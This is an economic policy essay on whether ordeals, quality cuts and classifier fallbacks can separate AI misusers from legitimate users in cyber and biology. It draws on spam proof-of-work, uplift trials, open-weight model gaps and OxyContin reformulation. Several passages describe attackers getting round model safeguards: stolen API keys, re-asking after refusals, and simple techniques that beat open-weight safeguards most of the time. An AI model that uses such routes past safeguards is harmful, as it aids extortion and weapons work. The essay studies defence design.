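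*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) suggested making a sender's computer solve a moderately hard puzzle before sending each message. The delay would hardly matter to someone who writes a few emails a day, but a spammer who sends millions would need far more computers. This should have been an easy case for an ordeal, because spammers earned only a fraction of a cent from each message, and most people probably value a message to a colleague far more.

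Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. They first assumed that spammers buy their own computers, and estimated that a spammer would need about $2 a day, $1 to run a computer and $1 for his labour. Spammers charged around 0.005 cents a message, but Laurie and Clayton thought the price could return to an earlier high of 0.1 cents because some advertisers made large profits on each sale. At that price, a spammer would cover the $2 by sending 2,000 messages a day. To limit a computer to that number, each puzzle has to take about 43 seconds.

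Even with the best puzzles available, a fast computer was about four times as quick as a slow one. Spammers would buy fast computers, so puzzles hard enough to limit them to 2,000 messages a day would limit an ordinary user with a slow machine to about 500. That is only about eight times the average computer's 60 or so legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists.

Spammers could also use other people's computers, and Laurie and Clayton considered a million machines taken over with viruses. To reduce spam to 1 per cent of legitimate email, the puzzle would have to take 346 seconds per message, which would limit each machine to 250 messages a day. That limit is only about four times what the average computer sent, and many legitimate users send far more than average. An office computer that sent 500 messages a day would need 48 hours of computing for each day's email. Using records from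 a large British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton concluded that puzzles hard enough to stop spam would also prevent a significant number of legitimate senders from sending as much email as before.

The hijacked machines undermined the ordeal because they let spammers solve the puzzles with other people's computing power. A spammer valued each message less than a legitimate sender did, but solving the puzzle used almost none of his own resources, so his rate of substitution, v/c, could be higher. Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable, according to CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure.

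Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring the puzzle only for messages that a spam filter flags as suspicious. Ordinary senders would then mostly avoid the puzzle, but only to the extent that the filter could already tell their messages from spam.

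## Who values these capabilities more, in biology and in cybersecurity?

An ordeal that is equally burdensome for everyone can keep misusers out only if they value access less than legitimate users do. Misusers rarely disclose what they would pay for a hacking tool, so researchers have to infer how much they value access from what they do with AI models and how much the models help people like them.

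### Value, uplift and harm

What a user would give for access depends partly on how much the model improves her chance of success, which researchers call uplift. For someone who wants the model for a single purpose,

v = (uplift × gain from success) + value of labour saved.

On average, a misuser's access adds harm equal to the uplift multiplied by what his victims lose if he succeeds, regardless of what he gains.

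Suppose an extortion gang has a 10 per cent chance of getting a $400,000 ransom from a hospital. A model would raise the chance to 15 per cent and save the gang $5,000 worth of work, so access is worth $25,000 to the gang. If a successful attack costs the hospital $4 million, access adds $200,000 to the expected harm. (These numbers are invented.)

Now suppose the hospital's security team could use the same model to cut the gang's chance of success by five percentage points. Access would then be worth $200,000 to the hospital, eight times what it is worth to the gang, because the hospital loses far more from an attack than the gang gains. But the gang can also use the model against other hospitals. With 20 targets, access is worth $500,000 to the gang, more than it is worth to any one hospital. The hospital may also value access at less than $200,000 if its patients bear some of the losses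 from a breach.

Which side values access more therefore depends on how much victims lose for every dollar criminals gain and how many victims each criminal can reach.

### What attackers do with AI models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included a lone political activist, groups of extortionists and a team of spies. According to Anthropic, each attacked several victims in a campaign that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

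The extortionists were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

Another attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Companies pay these bounties to people who report security flaws. An honest researcher who found the same flaws would have earned only the bounties, so a criminal can gain more from the same discovery, although he also risks prison.

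A model's price is a poor measure of how much such people value it. Customers pay $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) they send to Fable 5 and $50 per million it produces, so they presumably value it at least that much. But the ShinyHunters affiliates stole an API key, a code that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

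The spies worked in ways consistent with Russian state espionage and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. How much a spy agency would pay for access depends on how badly its government wants the information and what it would cost to get it some other way, so it isn't limited by the size of a ransom.

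Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show little about casual offenders, some of whom probably gain very little from each attempt, as spammers do. In a related analysis of 13,873 observations of malicious activity, Anthropic found that the most dangerous attackers stood out for having AI agents run the attack, not for the number of techniques they used. A gang values a capability more if it lets the gang reach more victims, which also increases the harm the gang does.

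The cases don't show how much difference the models made. In its report, Anthropic defines uplift as the extra harm an attacker caused by using AI, which combines the chance of success with the damage. It judges uplift from the speed, scale and depth of an attack, but it can't observe what the same attackers would have done to the same victims without AI. The attackers also used weaker models than Fable 5. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, which have extra safeguards.

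Developers are also unsure what their strongest models could do for an attacker. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

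### What defenders gain

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that its most capable models had helped the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and companies that run critical software, to secure important programs. It also reported that Stripe, a payments company, had used Fable 5 to make a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. This was ordinary engineering, but security teams also have to change large amounts of old code, so they might save a similar amount of work.

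Neither example compares defenders with attackers. Anthropic expects both to value the capability highly. It wrote that uplift from its strongest models is valuable to people who could profit from cyberattacks, so it expects them to try hard to get around its safeguards. This is a plausible guess about motives, but it doesn't show whether an extortion gang would value the capability more than a bank's security team would.

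### How much models help novices in biology

In biology, researchers have measured uplift in controlled trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Active Site, a research organisation, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA, which together modelled the work of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading mid-2025 models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

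Four of the 77 participants with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The models may have helped with individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of participants with models grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of those without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range is from 0.74 times, which would mean that models reduce the chance of success, to 2.62 times.

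The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the core tasks. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, but the tasks were much harder than expected and few people finished them. As a result, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also asked participants how useful they thought the models were. Over the eight weeks, people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while people with access became less convinced. This matters for screening because people decide whether to apply for access before they have used the models, so a misuser might go through a long ordeal to get a model that would hardly help him.

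Models help novices more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems to 10 people without a scientific or technical background and 47 with one. Some problems took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. About 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

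*Novice Uplift?*, a critical newsletter article, points out that AI raised novices' accuracy only from about 5 per cent to about 17 per cent. They still got most answers wrong, and a wrong answer partway through a long procedure can ruin the rest. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so some of the gap may close as people learn to use them.

A writer for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, helped run the Active Site trial and explains why it was needed. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory work. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

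Both trials used models from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. The trials show that a high test score can overstate what a novice can do in a laboratory, but they don't set an upper limit on how much today's models can help.

### How much models help trained people

In June 2026, Anthropic published a test of Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours, using the model to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Independent experts estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams with one.

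This gives a rough idea of how much the model is worth to a legitimate biologist. If a working day is worth $500, saving about 70 days is worth $35,000 on a single project. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on the graders' judgment, and no team attempted the task without the model.

Anthropic also asked five three-person teams to plan a catastrophic biological attack with the model's help. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. In a chemistry exercise, seven chemists who used the model did significantly better than three who had only the internet, though groups this small can differ a lot by chance.

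In September 2026, Anthropic published similar tests of Mythos 5.1. On a scale from 0 to 4, biology experts gave the model a median score of 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. In a new round of the crop exercise, the specialists did slightly better than the generalists, the opposite of the June result. Each round had only five or six teams, so neither result is reliable.

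The model was most useful to people who already knew the subject. Experts were more likely to notice its guessed numbers and overstated claims, while others built on its mistakes. Most trained biologists are legitimate users, and their expertise gives them an advantage over untrained misusers, but not over misusers with the same training.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, argue that researchers should measure uplift separately for different kinds of misuser. They expect lone attackers to gain mostly information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to use that help. States may gain relatively less because they already have experts, but a modest improvement could matter more when a state makes it.

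For example, suppose a model raises a lone attacker's chance of success from 0.1 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and a state's from 50 per cent to 55 per cent. The state gains 5 percentage points and the attacker gains 0.3, so if both wanted success equally, the state would value the model about 17 times as much. This is true even though the attacker's chance quadruples and the state's rises by only a tenth.

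### Are the gains to misusers large enough to matter?

The largest laboratory trial found no significant uplift on its main measure, and none of the attack plans in Anthropic's June trial held up. If the true uplift is close to zero, even someone determined to misuse the model gains almost nothing from access, and restrictions mostly hurt biologists.

Developers' claims are stronger. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable anywhere else. Its formal judgment of Mythos 5.1 is more cautious. Anthropic treats the model as if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, though the company says it is hard to be sure. It has concluded that the model cannot replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new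 weapon.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 OpenAI had classed GPT-5.5 as having high biological and chemical capability, while Google DeepMind had placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level. The two companies use different thresholds, so the labels don't show which model is more dangerous.

WDBO, an American radio station, reported that Anthropic had found unnamed users attempting research that could have led to biological weapons, including one who asked for help making a virus more harmful. Although these users wanted help, their attempts don't show how much the model would have improved their chances of success.

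A very small uplift can still matter if success would be catastrophic. Suppose a model raises one misuser's chance of causing $1 trillion of damage by one in 100,000. The expected harm is $10 million, about as much as 285 biologists would gain if each saved $35,000. The sceptic's case is strongest if the uplift is zero or misusers are extremely rare. The trials are far too small to detect an uplift of one in 100,000.

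### A misuser with a strong motive and little money

An ideological attacker doesn't expect to profit. If he is willing to die for his cause, he may also be willing to give everything he owns for a slightly better chance of success. But he may not own much, so his valuation looks low when measured in dollars, even though he would put in a lot of effort.

Suppose an extremist has $1,000 and a year of free time, while a university biologist can spend $5,000 from her grant but has only ten hours for an application. A $2,000 fee would admit her and keep him out, as long as he couldn't steal an account. A 20-hour application would do the opposite. Which of them appears to value access more therefore depends on whether the developer measures value by the money or the time they would spend. The fee isn't a general solution, because it would exclude poorer laboratories and admit any gang or state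 that could pay.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They argue from this case that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, practical skill usually learned from others, as a barrier. The case suggests that a committed attacker may put up with far more work than any developer could demand of its customers, though one man's success with chemistry doesn't show that a novice could produce a virus.

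Would-be mass murderers are also too rare to show up in data on ordinary users. If one applicant in a million is planning mass murder, the drop-out test that Yang and colleagues suggested would measure how much the other 999,999 value access. A developer could use it to learn a lot about biologists, but would still not know how much the would-be murderer values access.

### Where higher valuations go with greater harm

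The table gives rough judgments about the main groups. "Measured" means that a trial or a documented case supports the entry, even weakly, and "assumed" means that the entry rests on reasoning about the group's motives or resources.

| Group | Valuation | Ability to bear burdens | Harm if successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security teams | High (assumed) | High, with an employer's help (assumed) | Little (assumed) |
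| Casual hackers | Low (assumed) | Low (assumed) | Usually small (assumed) |
| Extortion gangs | High, but limited by profits (assumed) | High, partly through stolen accounts (measured) | Large (measured) |
| State hackers | High (assumed) | Very high (assumed) | Large (measured) |
| Legitimate biologists | High, from time saved (measured) | Moderate (assumed) | Little, apart from accidents (assumed) |
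| Untrained extremists | High in effort, low in money (assumed) | Much time, few credentials (assumed) | Possibly catastrophic (assumed) |
| Trained insiders | High (assumed) | High, with genuine credentials (assumed) | Possibly catastrophic (assumed) |
| State weapons programmes | Uncertain, as they have their own experts (assumed) | Very high (assumed) | Possibly catastrophic (assumed) |

Most of the entries are assumptions, including how much each misuser values access. If they are roughly right, casual hackers value access least and do the least damage, while gangs and states value it more and do more damage. An ordeal would therefore keep out the least dangerous attackers first. It is unknown whether gangs value access more than security teams do.

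In biology, who values access more may depend on whether it takes time or costs money. An untrained extremist may be willing to spend more time getting access than a legitimate biologist, in which case the person who values it more is also the more dangerous one. If access costs money, the biologist may be willing to pay more. A trained insider who intends harm is harder to separate from her colleagues with either burden, since she may have the same salary, the same documents and the same use for the model in her daily work.

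## What happens when misusers can go elsewhere?

So far we have assumed that legitimate users and misusers have equally good alternatives, so whoever values a capability most is the last to give it up. A misuser with a better alternative may give it up first, even if they value it most.

A user leaves a degraded service when its value to her, qv, falls below her outside option, r. This happens when quality, q, falls below r/v, the share of the capability's full value that she can get elsewhere. If the service keeps full quality but imposes an ordeal, she leaves when v − c falls below r. This happens when the ordeal's burden, c, exceeds v − r, the value she would lose by switching.

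Suppose a legitimate user values a capability at 100 and has an alternative worth 20, while a misuser values it at 150 and has an alternative worth 90. The misuser can get 60 per cent of the capability's value elsewhere, compared with only 20 per cent for the legitimate user. If the developer cuts quality to just under 60 per cent of its original level, the misuser leaves. The legitimate user keeps a service worth almost 60, which gives her a rent, or gain over her alternative, of about 40. The developer would have to impose a burden of 60 to drive the misuser out with an ordeal instead. The legitimate user would still stay, but her rent would be only 20.

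### Why the cut costs her less

With either device, the developer has to take 60 from the misuser. The ordeal takes 60 from the legitimate user as well. The cut takes 40 per cent of the value from each, which is 60 for the misuser but only 40 for the legitimate user, because she values the capability less. If both devices would drive the misuser out and keep the legitimate user in, she is better off with the cut whenever he values the capability more than she does. Tokarski's argument for ordeals uses the same arithmetic, but the people his designer wants to deter are those who value access least.

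The new result is consistent with the earlier proof that a misuser who values the capability more than the other user must get at least as much quality. That proof assumed that walking away had the same payoff for both users. Here, walking away is worth 90 to the misuser and 20 to the other user, so he may reject an offer that she accepts.

However, his alternative has to give him a larger share of the full model's value than hers gives her, not just more money. Suppose both could use an open-weight model that is 40 per cent as good as the developer's for any purpose. It would be worth 60 to him and 40 to her, but both would leave when the quality of the developer's model fell below 0.4, so no uniform cut in quality could separate them.

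Open-weight models may well benefit misusers more than legitimate users. A gang that runs a model on its own hardware doesn't have to worry that the developer will read its requests or close its account. A hospital gains less from that secrecy and may want a supplier it can hold responsible. But defenders use open-weight models too. Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, relied partly on them to fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

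### Harm after the misuser leaves

Governments already use differences in people's alternatives to screen them. Tokarski gives the example of social housing in unpopular neighbourhoods. Families with better options may not apply for it, which leaves more for poorer households. A family that stays in a private flat harms nobody by doing so, but a misuser who turns down a degraded model may carry out the same attack with another one.

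The next table extends the example to misusers with different alternatives. The assumption is that each unit of value a misuser gets, from any source, adds 10 units of harm to other people, so a misuser with full access would do 1,500 units of harm. The legitimate user's alternative is still worth 20.

| Worth of misuser's alternative | Quality at which he leaves | Her rent at that quality | Ordeal at which he leaves | Her rent with that ordeal | Harm prevented if he leaves |
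|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.1 | she leaves first | 135 | she leaves first | 1,350 |
| 60 | 0.4 | 20 | 90 | she leaves first | 900 |
| 90 | 0.6 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 600 |
| 120 | 0.8 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 300 |

A misuser with a better alternative is easier to drive away, so the legitimate user keeps more, but driving the misuser away also prevents less harm. When his alternative is worth 120, degrading outputs by 20 per cent drives him away but prevents only a fifth of the harm. When it is worth 15, driving him away would prevent nine-tenths of the harm, but both degraded outputs and identity checks make the legitimate user give up first.

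Cutting quality can still limit harm without driving anyone away. If the misuser's alternative is worth 15, the developer could cut quality to just above 0.2. The legitimate user would stay, with almost no rent, and the misuser would get about 30 from the service instead of 150. As in the earlier example, this caps everyone's capability.

A good alternative also limits how much harm a cap can prevent. In that example, the best common quality was about 0.37 when the misuser had no alternative. If he could get the equivalent of 0.5 elsewhere, a cap below 0.5 would prevent no more harm than a cap at 0.5, so the developer should raise it to 0.5. If the 10,000 legitimate users couldn't use the alternative themselves, they would gain another 132,000 in total from the higher cap, but the harm would be more than three times as large as when the misuser had no alternative.

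### How far behind are open-weight models?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models at hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

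Refusals hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again. The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Later estimates are similar. In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, also describes a test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

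The newest result, from December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, released K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, while Mythos 5 dates from June. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. So by November, someone denied the hacking skills of Mythos 5 could download a model with comparable skills, at least on these tests, though running a model of this size takes far more hardware than an ordinary computer has.

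A gap in months is a poor measure of how much weaker the alternative is, because capabilities advance in jumps. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was significantly worse at hacking than the best closed models. The Decoder reports that it scored 32.2 per cent on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, against 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. It never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so on 20 of 41 tasks. The closed models have since moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

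The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards for both comparisons, but a misuser normally has to deal with them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but AISI had also found little resistance in the open-weight models it tested. An attacker who can't get round a closed model's safeguards may do better with an open-weight model, even if the closed model is much stronger without its safeguards.

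Restricting a closed model therefore delays many misusers by around half a year instead of stopping them. Such a delay can give defenders valuable time. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders in Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar.

### Alternatives in biology

Open models may not lag closed ones by the same amount in biology as in cybersecurity. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag on its general index of capabilities at four months, but that index doesn't measure biology separately. The trials that measured uplift for novices compared access to AI models with access to the internet alone, so they don't measure how much a closed model adds for someone who could download an open one.

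A misuser in biology might also turn to specialised tools, such as models trained on genetic sequences. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading tools, which found that 61.5 per cent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans. Other researchers later trained it further on 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid virus that evade the immune system. These tools require expertise, so they are probably a better alternative for a trained insider than for an untrained extremist.

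### Moonshot's attempt to weaken an open-weight model

Moonshot tried to avoid making Kimi K3.1 Pro, an alternative available to everyone, better at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed during training that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises later in training. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

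Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test. The model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to take control. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on the same test, the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also an open model, solved 85.7 per cent.

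The cuts removed 9.5 points, about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Their effect on a misuser was probably smaller, since he could use DeepSeek's model instead. Without the cuts, the best open model on this test would have scored 90.5 per cent rather than 85.7, so a misuser who can use either model loses only 4.8 points.

This fits Moonshot's stated aim. Maier reports that the company did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that it considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argues that defenders benefit, for example when they check old code that rarely gets a security review.

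Even after the cuts, the alternative improved a great deal in about three months. If the scores were shares of the value of a perfect hacking model, a misuser whose only alternative was Moonshot's models would have left a closed model once its quality fell below 0.33 in July, or below 0.81 by late October. Legitimate users could download K3.1 Pro too, so they would also have become less tolerant of cuts in quality.

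### OxyContin and heroin

Researchers have measured this kind of displacement for a painkiller. OxyContin pills release a large dose of the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours, but misusers crushed them to get the whole dose at once. In 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced them with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed the pills whole got the same pain relief as before. The change was meant to make the pills worse for misusers, many of whom could switch to heroin.

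*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) studied the new pill's effects by comparing American states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. The new pill should have made more difference where more people had been crushing the old one. Because it arrived in every state at once, simply comparing the years before and after 2010 would have mixed its effect with those of other drug policies. Before 2010, heroin deaths had followed nearly the same trend in both groups of states.

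Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent nationally between 2010 and 2014. But heroin deaths began to rise faster in high-misuse states in the year after the pill was reformulated. For each percentage point by which the new pill reduced the rate of misuse, there were 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, compared with a national heroin death rate of 1.0 per 100,000 in 2010. Alpert and colleagues found no net effect on total overdose deaths.

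Alpert and colleagues estimated that the new pill may explain as much as 80 per cent of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013, though in the abstract of the published version they wrote only "a substantial share". One objection, from a review they cite, is that heroin use was already rising before 2010. They agree that deaths had risen slightly since 2007, but point out that this doesn't explain the sharp break in 2010. The result also held when they left out Florida, which was closing clinics that prescribed opioids freely. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths.

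The new pill sorted users well, driving away many misusers while placing little burden on patients. But it did not reduce overdose deaths, because the alternative misusers turned to was at least as deadly.

AI misusers may be less likely to seek a substitute than people who misused OxyContin, many of whom were addicted. A casual hacker, for example, may lose interest. Misusers who do switch to an open-weight model will usually get a weaker model than the closed one they gave up, whereas heroin is more dangerous than the pills it replaced. Displacement should therefore be less harmful for AI, unless misusers gain more from escaping the developer's monitoring than they lose in capability.

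The supply of alternatives also responds differently in drug markets and AI. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that over a longer period the reformulated pill led illegal drug markets to grow. Drug dealers earn money from each displaced user, but Moonshot and Zhipu publish models for reasons that have little to do with demand from criminals, and one more download costs them almost nothing.

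The early death figures may also not reflect one benefit of the new pill. Alpert told the American Economic Association that it might keep some people from starting to misuse opioids. Similarly, a restricted AI model might discourage someone who would have tried an attack only because the tool was readily available.

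## Can the damage be aimed at misusers?

A uniform cut in an AI model's quality affects everyone, while the crush-resistant OxyContin pill was worse only for people who tried to crush it. Developers can try to target the damage in a similar way by using a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users send and what the model writes. The classifier flags exchanges that look dangerous, and only those get a worse answer. When that answer comes from a weaker model, developers call it a fallback.

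A user's expected loss is the share of her requests that the classifier flags, multiplied by the share of value she loses each time. Suppose a fallback removes 40 per cent of an answer's value. The classifier flags 90 per cent of misusers' requests, 60 per cent of security professionals' and 2 per cent of everyone else's. (These numbers are invented.)

| User | Share of requests flagged | Expected loss of value | Selectivity compared with misusers |
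|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 90 per cent | 36 per cent | |
| Security professionals | 60 per cent | 24 per cent | 1.5 |
| Everyone else | 2 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 45 |

Selectivity, the misusers' loss divided by the legitimate users' loss, is 45 when the legitimate users are ordinary users but only 1.5 when they are security professionals. The fallback model's 40 per cent loss applies to both groups and cancels out of the ratio, so a weaker fallback model would increase everyone's losses without improving selectivity.

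An average over all legitimate users would hide this difference. If 2 per cent of them are security professionals, the average loss is about 1.3 per cent, which gives a selectivity of about 28. The damage then looks very well aimed at misusers, even though security professionals, who most need the capability, lose two-thirds as much as misusers do.

Even a selectivity of 1.5 can help. In an earlier example, a legitimate user valued a capability at 100 and had an alternative worth 20, while a misuser valued it at 150 and had an alternative worth 15. Any uniform cut or ordeal harsh enough to make the misuser leave would have made the legitimate user leave first. Suppose the developer instead refuses every flagged request, and the classifier flags 90 per cent of the misuser's requests and 60 per cent of the legitimate user's. The misuser keeps a tenth of the value, or 15, which is no better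 than his alternative, so he leaves. The legitimate user keeps 40, which is still better than her alternative, so she stays, but she loses 60 per cent of the capability's value.

This assumes that each flagged request does the same amount of damage to a user's work. In practice, one bad answer can spoil a long project, whether it is an attack or a test of a company's defences.

Most flags will also fall on legitimate users, because they far outnumber misusers. Suppose 10,000 people send one request each, including 200 security professionals and one misuser. The classifier would flag about 120 requests from the professionals and 196 from the other legitimate users, and it would have a 90% chance of flagging the misuser's request. Fewer than one in 300 flagged requests would come from the misuser.

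### Topics and motives

A classifier is far better at identifying a request's topic than the user's motive. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which looks the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker.

Anthropic describes the same difficulty in biology. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A classifier that reliably recognises work on toxins would flag both the captopril research and a poisoner's work.

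Removing a subject from a model's training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same limitation. A fallback at least leaves the strong model intact, so the developer can redraw the boundary later.

### The fallback in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its classifiers flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (extracting a model's capabilities to train a competing one). Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered the flagged requests instead. Users were told whenever this happened, but at launch Fable 5 also degraded some other outputs without telling them. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was far better for the user than a refusal.

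The cybersecurity classifier covered writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and other parts of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it. Anthropic ran a set of hacking tests in which Fable 5 blocked flagged requests instead of passing them on, and the model made no progress on any test. The testers did not try to evade the classifier, so the result suggests a flag rate close to 100 per cent for misusers who ask openly and a lower, unknown rate for those who try to evade it.

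Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related biology questions, but with Fable 5 it redirected most requests about biology and chemistry. It justified the change partly with a test in which Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. The virus was a harmless one that gene therapies use as a carrier. Models of Mythos 5's class did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

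Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The Hacker News pointed out that this figure includes requests Anthropic meant to catch, so it is an upper limit on the disruption to legitimate users, not a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom probably never ask about viruses or exploits. If 3 per cent of sessions involved those subjects and all of them triggered a fallback, the overall figure would still be under 5 per cent.

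Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A safety margin can be worth having even if it reduces selectivity. Suppose a narrow classifier flags 90 per cent of misusers' requests and 0.5 per cent of ordinary users', while a more cautious one flags 99 per cent and 2 per cent. Selectivity falls from 180 to about 50, but the share of misusers' requests that reach the strong model falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. That reduction matters more than the lost selectivity if a single good answer could contribute to a catastrophe.

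### What outside testers measured

Several organisations had trouble testing Fable 5 because they could not always tell which model had answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one index, found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8 per cent of tasks in place of Fable 5, mostly science questions. The mixture of models still ranked first on the index, with a score of 64.9.

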